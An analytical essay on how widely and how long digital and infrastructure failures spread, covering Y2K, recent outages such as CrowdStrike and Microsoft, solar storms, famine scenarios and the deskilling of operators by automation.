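This New Year may have been quiet because the repairs worked. Thomas, who led international Y2K services at the consultancy Deloitte & Touche, describes a 1997 test in which Chrysler set the clocks at a car plant to 31 December 1999. The security system shut down, and no one could get in or out. An IT manager at the supermarket chain Sainsbury's says in Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* that the tills and crucial parts of the supply chain would have stopped without repairs.

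A related fault had already occurred on 31 December 1996, when software at an aluminium plant could not handle the 366th day of a leap year and the sudden shutdown damaged equipment. A sister plant in Tasmania ran the same software, but its operators heard about the shutdown in time and used a manual override to avoid the same damage.

The other reading is that experts greatly overstated the danger. In *The Y2K scare*, the economist Quiggin (2005) argues that most of the money spent on preparing for Y2K was wasted. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, yet the country had no serious failures. Neither did most of the small American firms that had done little to prepare. Quiggin thinks nearly everyone could have waited for systems to fail and then fixed them, apart from the owners of a few critical systems that had to run continuously.

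Quiggin adds that the evidence was available before the date change. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35 per cent of failures would happen during 1999, as computers began to process dates in the following year. That implied about twice as many in 2000. Since nobody had reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, Quiggin's best estimate of critical failures in 2000 was also zero. This inference is too simple, because many of the systems that worked in 1999 had already been repaired. Thomas also reports that in December 1999 a Y2K fault in card machines delayed thousands of British retailers and their customers.

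Defenders of the repairs have several answers to the Italian example. According to the Senate committee, countries that started late could copy others' methods, and did more work in the last two months of 1999 than outsiders realised. Some organisations set their clocks back or switched to manual operation. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) adds that developing countries, Russia and eastern Europe depended less on technology and were more used to coping when it failed. Quiggin finds this explanation absurd for Italy, where computers were widespread, and argues that countries with older computers should have had more trouble. Italy did have some trouble, such as when a court in Bari accidentally erased its records for 1999.

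The risk of waiting depended partly on how many systems would fail at once. Suppose a town has ten engineers, each of whom can repair one system a day, and 100 systems will fail. If the failures are spread evenly over a year, each system is out of action for about a day. If they all happen on 1 January, the last ten systems are out of action for ten days. Quiggin expected the failures to be spread out because financial software works with past and future dates all year round.

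The best way to decide between the two readings would have been to take a random sample of unrepaired machines, set their clocks forward, and record how many failed and how long each took to fix. Researchers could also have compared shops that had the same tills but had prepared differently. A much higher failure rate among unrepaired tills would have supported the repairers, while little difference would have supported Quiggin.

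The food company Kraft examined 832 industrial controllers and found that 10 per cent used dates. Of those, 4 per cent, or about three controllers, had a fault. Kraft might have fixed so few machines as they failed, but it considered them all critical because a faulty controller could leave food undercooked.

Nobody seems to have done such tests systematically. Quiggin found no cost-benefit review conducted afterwards in Australia or the United States, and a National Academies study of the US Air Force says that surprisingly little analysis appeared after 1 January 2000.

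The surviving evidence suggests that each side was right about different machines. Tests found real faults worth fixing in tills, security systems and business software, but fears about embedded chips, the small processors inside other equipment, were badly exaggerated. Early forecasts were that 2 to 3 per cent of these chips would fail, whereas testing in late 1999 pointed to 0.001 per cent, at least 2,000 times lower. The Senate committee reported both figures and still thought the spending was justified, because the danger had looked real in 1998.

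Y2K offers only modest reassurance about other digital failures, because everyone knew the date years in advance. Engineers could rehearse, hire extra staff and stand by at midnight. Faulty updates and cable breaks happen without such warning. Thomas thinks the risk of catastrophic failure was much higher in 2017 than in 1999.

### Older dependencies

Sceptics can also argue that advanced societies have long depended on systems that few people understand. Most people could not grow wheat or explain how a grid operator matches electricity supply to demand. Yet average life expectancy worldwide has more than doubled since 1900, partly because of pumped clean water, modern hospitals and farms that use manufactured fertiliser. A town that had rejected all of these in 1900 for fear of a breakdown would have kept losing people to dirty water and bad harvests.

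Lawson describes how Americans in the early 20th century already worried that criminals they called "wire devils" could use the telegraph to crash the whole economy. The economy crashed in 1929 and 2008, but for other reasons.

Clean water and electricity lengthened lives, which is a strong argument against avoiding dependence altogether, but hardly anyone proposes that. These benefits did not come from lacking a fallback. A hospital with a generator benefits as much from the grid as one without, and depends on it less. A long record of benefits is also weak evidence about rare disasters. Older systems tended to fail in one region at a time, whereas a software fault can reach every continent within hours.

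Another version of the argument is that losing computers would only set rich countries back a few decades. Sommer and Brown quote the RAND researcher Martin Libicki, who argued that the United States could still have an economy as modern as that of about 1960 with every computer network shut down, or about 1995 with only the public networks shut down. He added that the setback could only be temporary, since cyberattacks rarely break equipment.

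But the economy of 1960 had filing clerks, telephone operators and warehouses full of spare stock. A country that lost its networks tomorrow would have 1960's technology without the people and equipment that made it work, and the world now has more than twice as many people to feed. Libicki's comparison is a reasonable guide to where a country might settle after a few years of rebuilding, but a much less useful guide to the first month, when people would need food and medicine.

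### Connection is not the same as spread

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) explains why close interconnection, a common starting point for fears of digital catastrophe, is not enough to show that one would occur. The paper is about how artificial intelligence might lead to extinction, but its method applies more widely. It treats the first failure, its spread, the failure of safeguards and the loss of any realistic chance to recover as separate steps, and evidence for one does not automatically support the others. Even an unprecedented global disaster would not necessarily cause extinction, because people live in many places and in different circumstances.

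A map of connections therefore shows only where a failure could spread. Two hospitals that use the same data centre look the same on the map, but if the centre fails, one may have to turn patients away while the other carries on with copies of its records stored on site. Sommer and Brown cite research on power grids which found that many models based on network diagrams gave misleading results. Connections can also stop a failure from spreading, as when one grid sends electricity to another that is running short.

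The same standard applies to the sceptics. Sienicki and Sienicki say that blocking one route to disaster reduces the risk from that route, but that the other routes need checking before anyone draws conclusions about the total risk. Evidence that internet traffic can be rerouted around a broken cable does not show that a hospital can manage without its records.

The threshold for a global catastrophe is also lower than for extinction, since recovery would not have to fail forever. For most software failures, sceptics have good reasons to expect repairs long before deaths reached a catastrophic scale. Those reasons apply much less to a solar storm that destroyed hundreds of transformers in several countries, because people would have to improvise for months.

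## How far digital failures spread and how long they last

Much of the sceptics' evidence comes from failures that ended quickly. Outages since 2022 are a new test of their view, because more services now run on the systems of a few large companies.

### Six failures since 2022

| Failure | Cause | Reach | Length | Estimated cost | Known deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tonga's cable, January 2022 | Volcanic eruption | One country of about 100,000 people | Five weeks | No separate figure for the cable | None from the loss of the cable |
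| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Faulty update to security software | More than 8 million computers worldwide | Hours to about ten days | $400 million to $1.5 billion, insured losses only | None confirmed |
| Iberian blackout, April 2025 | Runaway voltage on the grid | Nearly 60 million people | Up to about 16 hours | About €1.6 billion in Spain | At least eight |
| Amazon cloud, October 2025 | Clash between two automatic programs | Services worldwide that relied on data centres in Virginia | About 15 hours | $38 million to $581 million, insured losses only | None confirmed |
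| Microsoft, November 2026 | Dormant software defect | Reports from 74 countries and territories within an hour | Nearly 24 hours | $300 million to $500 million, insured losses only | None confirmed |
| US air traffic, November 2026 | Wrongly configured router | Flights across the United States | Five hours, then days of delays | No reliable figure | None known |

The most widespread digital failures were over within days. The longest affected only one small country, Tonga. A repair ship had to come from Papua New Guinea to mend its international cable, and the separate cable to its outer islands took about 18 months to repair.

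The Iberian blackout began in the electricity grid rather than in a computer. Rising voltage made generators disconnect to prevent damage, which pushed the voltage higher and made more disconnect. Grid operators could use power from France and Morocco to help them restart, which would have been impossible if those countries had also lost power.

Amazon traced its outage to two automatic programs that maintain the list of internet addresses for one of its databases. One program ran late and replaced a new list with an old one. The other then deleted the old list as out of date, which left no addresses. Engineers restored the list in less than three hours, but other Amazon services that depended on the database took until the afternoon to recover.

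The costs in the table are rough. The figures for Microsoft and CrowdStrike come from an analyst at the credit rating agency Morningstar DBRS, as reported in Reuters' *Microsoft restores service to Outlook and Teams after global outage* (2026). Insurance covers only part of what companies lose. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the CrowdStrike failure cost the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion in direct losses. Even that is less than a hundredth of Lloyd's lowest estimate for a severe solar storm in North America.

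### One bad file on eight million computers

CrowdStrike sells security software called Falcon, which watches a computer for signs of an attack. It runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a serious error stops the whole machine. The company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how a small file caused that error on 19 July 2024:

1. In February, CrowdStrike added a new way of detecting attacks. Its detection files could refer to 21 pieces of information, but the program on customers' computers supplied only 20.
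2. The first files of this kind accepted any value for the 21st item, so the program never tried to read it.
3. On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out a file that did require the 21st item. Its checking software passed the file because it, too, assumed that the item would be there.
4. Falcon looked for the missing item, read a part of the computer's memory that it should not have touched, and crashed Windows.
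5. Many computers crashed again each time they restarted, because Falcon loads early and read the same file.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. This protected computers that had not yet received it, but many of the others crashed before they could download the correction. Someone had to start each crashed computer in a special mode and delete the file. Encrypted disks also required a recovery key, which some organisations kept on servers that had crashed too.

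If each repair took 15 minutes, eight million repairs would take two million hours of work, but 100,000 technicians could finish them with 20 hours of work each. The failure affected many computers but did not last very long because thousands of organisations could repair their own machines at the same time. By 29 July, the number of Windows computers online and running Falcon was back to about 99 per cent of its usual level.

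Microsoft estimated that the crash hit less than 1 per cent of all Windows computers, but these included machines at airlines, hospitals and banks, so it disrupted far more than 1 per cent of what people needed to do that day. Customers of other security companies kept working, and some could help those affected.

### How Microsoft's backup arrangements spread the failure

Sienicki and Sienicki describe the danger as a disturbance that spreads while weakening the mechanisms that normally contain it. Something similar happened in Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, on 12 November 2026.

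The fault began with a July update to the gateway servers, which pass users' traffic to the service. Under heavy load, tasks on a server waited for one another until it ran out of processing power and memory. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) explains that Microsoft had tested the update under load, but mostly on weaker machines with fewer processor cores. The problem was worse on newer machines with more cores, so the tests missed it.

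The defect had no noticeable effect for more than three months. According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), three conditions together triggered it: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams messaging service had moved to the Exchange gateways, and North American use was at its daily peak. Without the defect, the servers would have handled all three at once. Microsoft's preliminary account had instead attributed the loss of capacity, nearly 14 per cent, to an unrelated problem the day before.

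When one server stopped responding, the system sent its traffic to the next healthy one. This is normally a good way to contain a failure, but here it pushed the next server over the same limit. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 servers share 7,000 requests a second. Each should be able to handle 120 a second, but the hidden defect makes it stop responding at 100. On a busy day the total rises to 8,700, an average of 87 per server.

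| Situation | Working servers | Requests per second for each | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary day | 100 | 70 | All cope |
| Ordinary traffic, 14 servers missing | 86 | 81 | All cope |
| Busy day, no servers missing | 100 | 87 | All cope |
| Busy day, 14 servers missing | 86 | 101 | The first servers fail |
| Busy day, 30 more servers fail | 56 | 155 | The rest fail faster |

Once the first server fails, the load on the others can only rise. In the real outage, more than 80 per cent of the servers were unresponsive within two hours. Restarting them one by one did not work, because waiting traffic overwhelmed each server as soon as it came back. In the invented example, 20 restarted servers would each face 435 requests a second.

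Microsoft usually reverses a bad update, but the one that caused this Exchange Online outage was months old, and the quick methods of reversal no longer worked. Engineers had to write a new update that restored the earlier behaviour. *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026* (Redmond, 2026) gives the official length as 23 hours and 50 minutes, although email began arriving again at Redmond's organisation after nearly 18 hours.

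The outage is a good example of what Perrow called a normal accident. Three harmless conditions combined with a fault nobody knew about, and the automatic transfer of traffic left no time to work out what was happening. More than 430 million people use the software, according to ABC News' *Microsoft says services fully restored after hourslong global outage* (2026), yet the consequences were modest for a failure in something so widely used. A judge in Manchester sent a jury home. British police could not take crime reports online, but Reuters found that London's police could still respond to calls. Parts of the health service used paper, and a Taiwanese financial company confirmed trades by fax.

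Organisations that ran Microsoft's software on their own servers avoided the worst effects of the failure, as did applications with no connection to Exchange Online. The failure spread easily across borders but not far into systems that worked differently.

### Why American flights stopped

The United States stopped most flights from taking off about four hours after Microsoft's incident officially ended, while the company was still restoring service to some customers. The FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop* says the agency, which runs American air traffic control, had a technical problem at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on 13 November and stopped departures as a precaution.

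The problem began when a configuration error made one new router in Arkansas send more data than older, slower equipment across the country could handle, according to King's *Router In Arkansas Sparked FAA's Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026). EconoTimes' *FAA Network Instability Disrupts 17 Centers, Prompts Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026) reports communications trouble at 17 centres. The router had been installed to make the system more reliable, as part of a programme to replace ageing equipment. After the failure, the FAA halted the installation of new routers, as Richardson (2026) reports in *FAA halting installation of new routers after communications failure*.

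Daily Baltic's *Digital dependence can disrupt society without AI or hackers* (2026) summarises a commentary by the Estonian broadcaster Kristjan Port, who points out that people chose to stop the flights after the router problem because they could not be sure of their radio and radar. More than 3,500 aircraft were already in the air. Officials quoted in ABC News' *Trump administration blames ‘overloaded’ systems for ground stop* (2026) said that nobody was in danger, although 827 flights turned back or were diverted.

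Stopping flights avoided a small risk of a collision but was certain to cause major disruption. Airlines had scheduled about 11,000 more flights that day, with more than 1.5 million passengers. The FAA counted about 12,462 cancellations on 13 November, not all of them because of the stop, while Richardson gives a total of nearly 20,000. The stop lasted five hours, but airlines needed days to get aircraft and crews back to the right places.

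When a digital system fails, air traffic controllers can reduce the danger by letting fewer aircraft take off. Many services can't reduce demand in this way. A hospital has to keep treating the patients it already has, and people still need water when a water company's systems fail, so these services are a better guide to how a digital failure could kill people.

UNDRR and its partners fear that one failure could use up the capacity to deal with the next. The two November failures happened close together, but the official explanations do not connect them. The people trying to repair the air traffic network still had power and phones.

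### What happens to services after floods and cyclones

The best evidence on how failures spread between kinds of infrastructure comes from simulations. In *Infrastructure failure cascades quintuple risk of storm and flood-induced service disruptions*, Mühlhofer, Bresch and Koks (2024) modelled the physical damage from 700 past floods and tropical cyclones in 30 countries. They combined this with a map of how infrastructure networks depend on one another to work out which people would lose basic services such as power, communications, transport and health care.

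Between 64 and 89 per cent of the service disruptions in the floods and cyclones studied were attributed to cascading failures rather than to direct damage. In nearly three-quarters of these events, services also failed outside the area hit. A clinic on a hill might stay dry, for example, but lose power because water has reached a substation in the valley.

If cascades account for 64 per cent of disruptions, total disruption is about 2.8 times what direct damage alone would cause, rising to about nine times if the share is 89 per cent. The "quintuple" in the title corresponds to a share of 80 per cent.

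*When digital systems fail*, by UNDRR and its partners, takes two of its most striking figures from a study by Mühlhofer and colleagues. One is that up to 89 per cent of digital disruptions from natural hazards come from secondary effects. But the study measured disruptions to basic services in general, including roads and health care, so it gives no figure for digital failures alone. The 89 per cent is also the top of the study's range. UNDRR's footnote lists the wrong lead author for the study.

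The other figure is more accurate. UNDRR and its partners say that up to ten times as many people can be affected as were initially exposed. Mühlhofer and colleagues found that services could fail for up to ten times as many people as were physically affected. These measures differ slightly, since someone can live in the path of a cyclone and suffer no damage. Ten is also the maximum, not the usual ratio.

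Mühlhofer and colleagues give good reason to think that counting only damaged buildings badly understates a disaster. They do not show that failures spread without limit, since floods and cyclones are regional and a failure can reach ten times as many people without leaving the country. Their numbers come from a model, so they depend on how accurately it maps the real connections and backups.

### Counting the deaths

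Deaths from an outage are easy to miss. The highest count Lawson mentioned for the North American blackout of August 2003 was 11. In *Lights Out*, Anderson and Bell (2012) compared deaths in New York City during the blackout with the number expected on similar days. They estimated about 90 extra deaths, an increase of 28 per cent. Most were from disease rather than accidents, so people may not have linked individual deaths to the blackout. The count of eight deaths after the Iberian blackout, some from candle fires and generator fumes, may also be too low.

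The number of users a failure affects is a poor guide to how many people will die. In September 2025 the Australian phone company Optus upgraded a firewall and accidentally blocked hundreds of emergency calls over more than 13 hours. Ordinary calls still worked, so for most of that time the company did not realise how serious the problem was. Reports linked the failure to at least two deaths. Microsoft's outage affected far more people, but few of them depended on email for their survival.

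Ransomware attacks on hospitals are the best-studied example of what happens when medical staff lose access to their computers. In these attacks, criminals lock a hospital's files and demand money to unlock them. Nurses then have the same difficulty finding a patient's test results as they would after an accidental computer failure.

McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay (2023), in *Hacked to Pieces?*, matched ransomware attacks on American hospitals with Medicare records. They looked at patients who were already in hospital when an attack began, since the attack could not have influenced who was admitted. About 3 in 100 Medicare patients normally die during a hospital stay, but during an attack about 4 in 100 did. They estimated that attacks between 2016 and 2021 killed 42 to 67 Medicare patients. The true total is probably higher, because the estimate leaves out patients with other insurance or none.

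Harm can also spread to hospitals whose computers work. Dameff and colleagues (2023), in *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, studied two emergency departments in San Diego after an attack on a neighbouring hospital group in 2021. Ambulance arrivals rose 35 per cent, and alerts for suspected strokes rose from 59 to 102. The typical wait grew from 21 minutes to 31. These hospitals took in extra patients, but in a nationwide failure there might be no working hospital nearby.

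Individual deaths are harder to attribute to cyberattacks. In 2020, a woman died after a cyberattack in Düsseldorf forced her ambulance to drive to another city. German prosecutors concluded that she would probably have died anyway. In Britain, a hospital trust confirmed in 2025 that a long wait for a blood test, after a 2024 cyberattack on a laboratory company, had contributed to a patient's death.

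There is evidence that the CrowdStrike outage disrupted hospitals, but no estimate of any resulting deaths. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully et al., 2025) found disruption at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals by scanning their networks from the outside. CrowdStrike rejected the study, and a scan cannot show whether any patient was harmed. Most of the services came back within hours, which probably limited the damage.

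The New York blackout caused about 90 extra deaths over two days in a city of about 8 million people. At the same rate, a blackout affecting all 8 billion people in the world would cause about 45,000 extra deaths a day, or 16 million in a year. That would be one of the worst disasters in history, but it is only about a fiftieth of the 800 million deaths in Arnscheidt and colleagues' threshold for a global catastrophe.

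The death rate would rise sharply if taps stayed dry or shops stayed empty for weeks. During their outage, New Yorkers had food in their kitchens and could get help from places that still had power. We can therefore infer little about a very long outage from a short one. A solar storm is the main natural hazard that might cause a very long outage.

### How likely a severe solar storm is

UNDRR and its partners report estimates from under 2 per cent to about 12 per cent for the chance that a solar storm as strong as the 1859 Carrington event will hit Earth in the next ten years. If the chance is *p* in every decade, the chance of at least one such storm in a century is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰.

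| Chance per decade | Chance per century | Average time between storms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 per cent | 18 per cent | About 500 years |
| 12 per cent | 72 per cent | About 80 years |

The gap is wide because researchers have to estimate the frequency of very strong storms mostly from data on weaker ones. Riley (2012), in *On the Probability of Occurrence of Extreme Space Weather Events*, obtained the 12 per cent figure by assuming that storms become rarer with strength in a fixed mathematical pattern called a power law. Moriña and colleagues (2019), in *Probability Estimation of a Carrington-like Geomagnetic Storm*, used a different statistical model and got 0.46 to 1.88 per cent. Both models have to fit the data on common storms, but they give different estimates for rare ones, and there is hardly any data to check those estimates against.

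The record since 1859 does not show which estimate is right. If no storm has matched the Carrington event in those 167 years, the low estimate looks better. The chance of such a long gap is 71 per cent at a rate of 2 per cent a decade, compared with 12 per cent at the higher rate. But some researchers think a storm in May 1921 was about as strong. If so, there has been exactly one match since 1859, and the chance of that is almost the same at both rates (24 per cent at the low rate and 25 per cent at the higher one). The evidence therefore depends heavily on the strength of the 1921 storm, which few instruments were available to measure.

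### Whether the transformers would survive

A geomagnetic storm can be likely without a catastrophe being likely, because only widespread damage to transformers would keep the power off for months. During a storm, changes in the Earth's magnetic field drive slowly varying currents through long power lines and into transformers. These currents make transformers disturb the grid's voltage, which can cause a blackout within minutes. They can also heat parts of a transformer until it is damaged.

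The most alarming estimate comes from *Geomagnetic Storms and Their Impacts on the U.S. Power Grid* (2010), in which the American consultant John Kappenman calculated that a very severe storm could put more than 300 large transformers at risk and leave over 130 million people without power. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the grid, disagreed. In *Effects of Geomagnetic Disturbances on the Bulk Power System* (2012), it concluded that the most likely worst result was voltage collapse, not the destruction of hundreds of transformers.

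An early collapse could protect equipment, because a transformer that is switched off does not overheat in the same way. But if Kappenman were right, the power companies that the corporation regulates would have to pay for much of the protection, so it is reasonable to want independent evidence.

Past solar storms give some evidence for both brief disruption and lasting damage. The 1989 storm blacked out Quebec for nine hours and ruined a large transformer at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey. The plant got a replacement in about six weeks because a spare happened to be available. Several South African transformers failed in the months after a 2003 storm, which suggests that damage can develop slowly and be easy to miss. In May 2024, the strongest storm in two decades disrupted satellite positioning for American farmers during planting season but caused no major blackout. All of these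 storms were weaker than the Carrington event.

Britain's Royal Academy of Engineering made an intermediate estimate in *Extreme Space Weather* (2013). In its reasonable worst case, about 13 transformers in Great Britain would be damaged. Most sites have more than one transformer, so the Academy expected only a couple of places to lose their grid connection for a long time.

The difference between losing 13 transformers and losing 300 matters more than the difference between 2 per cent and 12 per cent. A country could probably borrow, move or rebuild 13 transformers while most people still had power. It might not be able to do that for hundreds, especially if other countries were ordering replacements from the same factories. Both transformer figures could be right, because Britain and the United States have different grids. But nobody has shown that a storm would destroy large numbers of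 transformers across most of the world.

### From lost infrastructure to famine

The main attempt to link infrastructure failure to mass death concerns food. Researchers use the term global catastrophic infrastructure loss for an event that disables electricity and industry across much of the world for a long time. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2024) examines how such an event would affect harvests of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat, the four most important staple crops.

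Researchers built a statistical model that relates crop yields around the world to local growing conditions and inputs such as fertiliser, pesticides, machinery and irrigation. They then reduced or removed the industrial inputs in the model. In the first year, farmers ration existing stocks of fuel, fertiliser and pesticides, and yields fall by 15 to 37 per cent, depending on the crop. Once the stocks run out, yields are 35 to 48 per cent below normal.

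The losses would be uneven. Parts of Europe, the Americas, India, China and Indonesia could lose up to 75 per cent, while most African countries would lose less because their farmers use fewer industrial inputs, such as diesel for tractors. This supports Manheim's concern about modern farms.

The model may be too optimistic because it is based partly on data from places where farmers already manage with little machinery. Those farmers have draught animals, hand tools and suitable seed. A farmer in Iowa who suddenly lost her tractor would have none of these, and might get a much smaller harvest than the model predicts. But harvests could also be larger than predicted if people planted different crops or moved to the countryside to work.

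A 48 per cent fall in yields would not necessarily leave half the world without food, because some crops now used for animal feed and fuel could feed people instead. *Redefining Agricultural Yields* (Cassidy and colleagues, 2013) estimated that people eat only 55 per cent of the world's crop calories directly, while 36 per cent goes to animals and 9 per cent to fuel and other industrial uses. People get back only about a tenth of the animals' share as meat, milk and eggs.

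Suppose the world normally grows 100 units of food, and people get 55 units from crops and about 4 from animals, a total of 59. If harvests fell by 48 per cent and people ate all of the remaining 52 units themselves, they would have 88 per cent of what they had before. There would still be hunger, but much less than if their food had also fallen by 48 per cent.

Getting the food to people would be the harder problem. Grain in Kansas can't feed someone in Lagos if ports have no power and ships have no fuel. Countries with a surplus might also refuse to export it. The calculation assumes almost perfect sharing, which has never happened in an ordinary famine and would be harder with few working phones or lorries.

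The argument that a digital failure could kill a tenth of humanity therefore has four steps:

1. An accident leaves most of the world without electricity and industry for many months.
2. Farmers run out of fuel, fertiliser and pesticides, and yields fall by a third to a half.
3. People fail to make up the loss by eating animal feed, wasting less and moving food to where it is needed.
4. Hunger and the diseases that come with it kill at least 800 million people.

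Moersdorf and colleagues provide evidence for the second step. The third is plausible, and if it went badly enough, the fourth could follow. The first step is the weakest because they assume it. Their leading example is a nuclear war in which high-altitude explosions send out electromagnetic pulses that damage electrical equipment. Such a war is neither accidental nor mainly a digital failure, and many people would already count it as a global catastrophe.

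None of the six failures in the first table comes close to the first step. Microsoft's outage reached much of the world but lasted a day and didn't cut off electricity, while Tonga's lasted five weeks but affected only about one person in 80,000 worldwide. A software fault could well be larger than either, but to reach the first step it would also have to keep engineers from restarting power stations and factories for months. The most credible accident that could do this is a solar storm that destroys hundreds of transformers, but even Kappenman's estimate covers only the United States.

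## Whether people can still understand and run the systems they depend on

How long a digital failure lasts depends partly on the people who have to cope with it. If the screens go blank in a power company's control room, the engineers on duty need the skill to run the network by telephone and paper. They need to understand the control system well enough to find the fault. They also need to be able to intervene, which requires switches that a crew can work by hand and the authority to use them. A company can lose any one of these and keep the others, so testing one does not show whether it still has the rest.

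### What automation leaves for people to do

Designers often automate a job because they think human operators are unreliable. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, observed that these designers then leave people the tasks nobody could work out how to automate. Automating the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder. Bainbridge was writing mainly about industrial plants, where an operator watches an automatic system and takes over if it goes wrong.

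An experienced plant operator can bring a temperature smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments. A beginner overshoots, corrects too far and overshoots again. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching an automatic system run the plant may control it like a beginner. When she has to take over, it will probably be because something has gone wrong, and she will need more skill than usual.

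Operators of automated plants forget how the process works, because people remember best what they use often. Bainbridge reported a worry that these plants were relying on operators who had learned by running the process by hand, and that later operators would never get that experience. Operators also need to know what the plant has been doing recently. People who ran a plant by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for it, but nobody can do that in an emergency.

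Watching the system is also hard. After about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where very little happens. An alarm can alert them to problems, but then someone has to notice if the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write numbers down without taking them in.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time in every shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. Trainers cannot simulate a fault they have not thought of, so operators also need to learn general ways of solving problems. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice.

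Some earlier experiments support the argument that automation leaves operators out of practice, but this doesn't settle whether automation does more harm than good. Suppose a plant has 100 emergencies a year and its operators mishandle 1 per cent of them, causing one accident a year. Automation cuts the emergencies to 10. If operators lose so much skill that they mishandle 20 per cent of those, the plant will have two accidents a year. If they mishandle 5 per cent, it will have one every two years and be safer than before. Whether automation makes the plant safer depends on how much skill the operators lose, so researchers have to measure that loss.

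### Pilots without their automation

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots flew some stretches with the autopilot and others without the autopilot or the flight director, a display that shows the pilot how to steer. Only two said they ever practised with all of these aids off.

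The pilots' hand-flying was a little rusty but mostly sound. During the arrival, they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude in 1 of 48 cases with the autopilot and in 5 of 48 with neither aid. The difference could easily have been due to chance.

The pilots did much worse at the thinking that goes with flying by hand. The researchers took away the computer that normally handles navigation and asked them to use radio beacons, which all of them had learned to do but none had practised recently. Nearly all could still work the equipment, but only one of the 16 got through the arrival, the approach and an abandoned landing without a significant error. Three descended below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing.

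The researchers also made instruments fail, after secretly disabling the system that warns of such failures:

| Faulty instrument | Pilots who noticed a problem | Pilots who diagnosed it | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altimeter | 16 of 16 | 13 of 16 | 12 strayed from their altitude |
| Heading indicator | 15 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 6 strayed from their heading |
| All airspeed indicators | 16 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 15 flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning |

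Almost all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but many did not identify the problem in time. Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session made more navigation errors and set off more stall warnings. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may keep their thinking skills if they closely follow what the automation is doing, but a correlation among 16 pilots cannot establish this.

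These results fit Bainbridge's account of fading knowledge better than her account of fading physical skill. But Casner and colleagues measured only how well the pilots performed without automation, and inferred that the pilots had once been better. They did not test the same pilots earlier in their careers or compare them with pilots who had always navigated by hand. A real crew would also have had its warning system and a copilot who was free to point out mistakes.

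### Doctors before and after AI

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared the same 19 experienced doctors before and after their four Polish centres began using AI in late 2021. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The AI software marks suspicious growths on the screen. The centres used it on some days but not others, so the researchers could see how the doctors did without it once they were used to having it.

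In the three months before the doctors began using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 procedures. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the 648 procedures they did without AI. The fall was 6 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference.

The doctors may have come to rely on the software, but other things also changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and they did nearly twice as many procedures as before. Busier doctors might look less carefully, but the researchers had no record of how long each examination took. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that the number of advanced growths found per procedure did not fall significantly, which would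 be hard to explain if the doctors had become worse at spotting them.

The Polish figures contain another reason for doubt. When the doctors used AI in the later period, they found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, which is also lower than before AI arrived. This could mean that they had lost skill and the software only partly made up for it, but it could equally mean that the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

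Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, ran a prospective trial in Norway to find out whether using AI makes doctors better or worse at finding growths. They expected doctors to find more with AI and to keep that improvement without it. Thirteen doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI, and after the researchers had taken it away. The Norwegian figures are for polyps of at least 5 millimetres, so only the changes within each row of this table are comparable:

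| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after using it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4 per cent | 25.3 per cent | 22.4 per cent |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3 per cent | 26.7 per cent | 27.2 per cent |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9 per cent | 39.5 per cent | 36.3 per cent |

After the Norwegian doctors stopped using AI, their performance did not differ significantly from before they had used it. The trial was too small to rule out a slight lasting loss, but its statistical range for both groups excludes a loss as large as the Polish one. Both studies could still be right. The Polish doctors worked with AI on some days and without it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off. If so, a hospital that lost its AI would be at greatest risk in the first days, when a digital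 failure would do its damage.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, calls the Polish result a signal, meaning it suggests a hypothesis without establishing it. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American there was "no established solution against deskilling right now".

### Skills that people never learn

Bainbridge worried that the next generation of operators might never learn the skills that current operators risk forgetting. A pilot who learned to navigate by radio beacon can recover the skill with practice, but one who has only ever used the computer would have to learn it for the first time.

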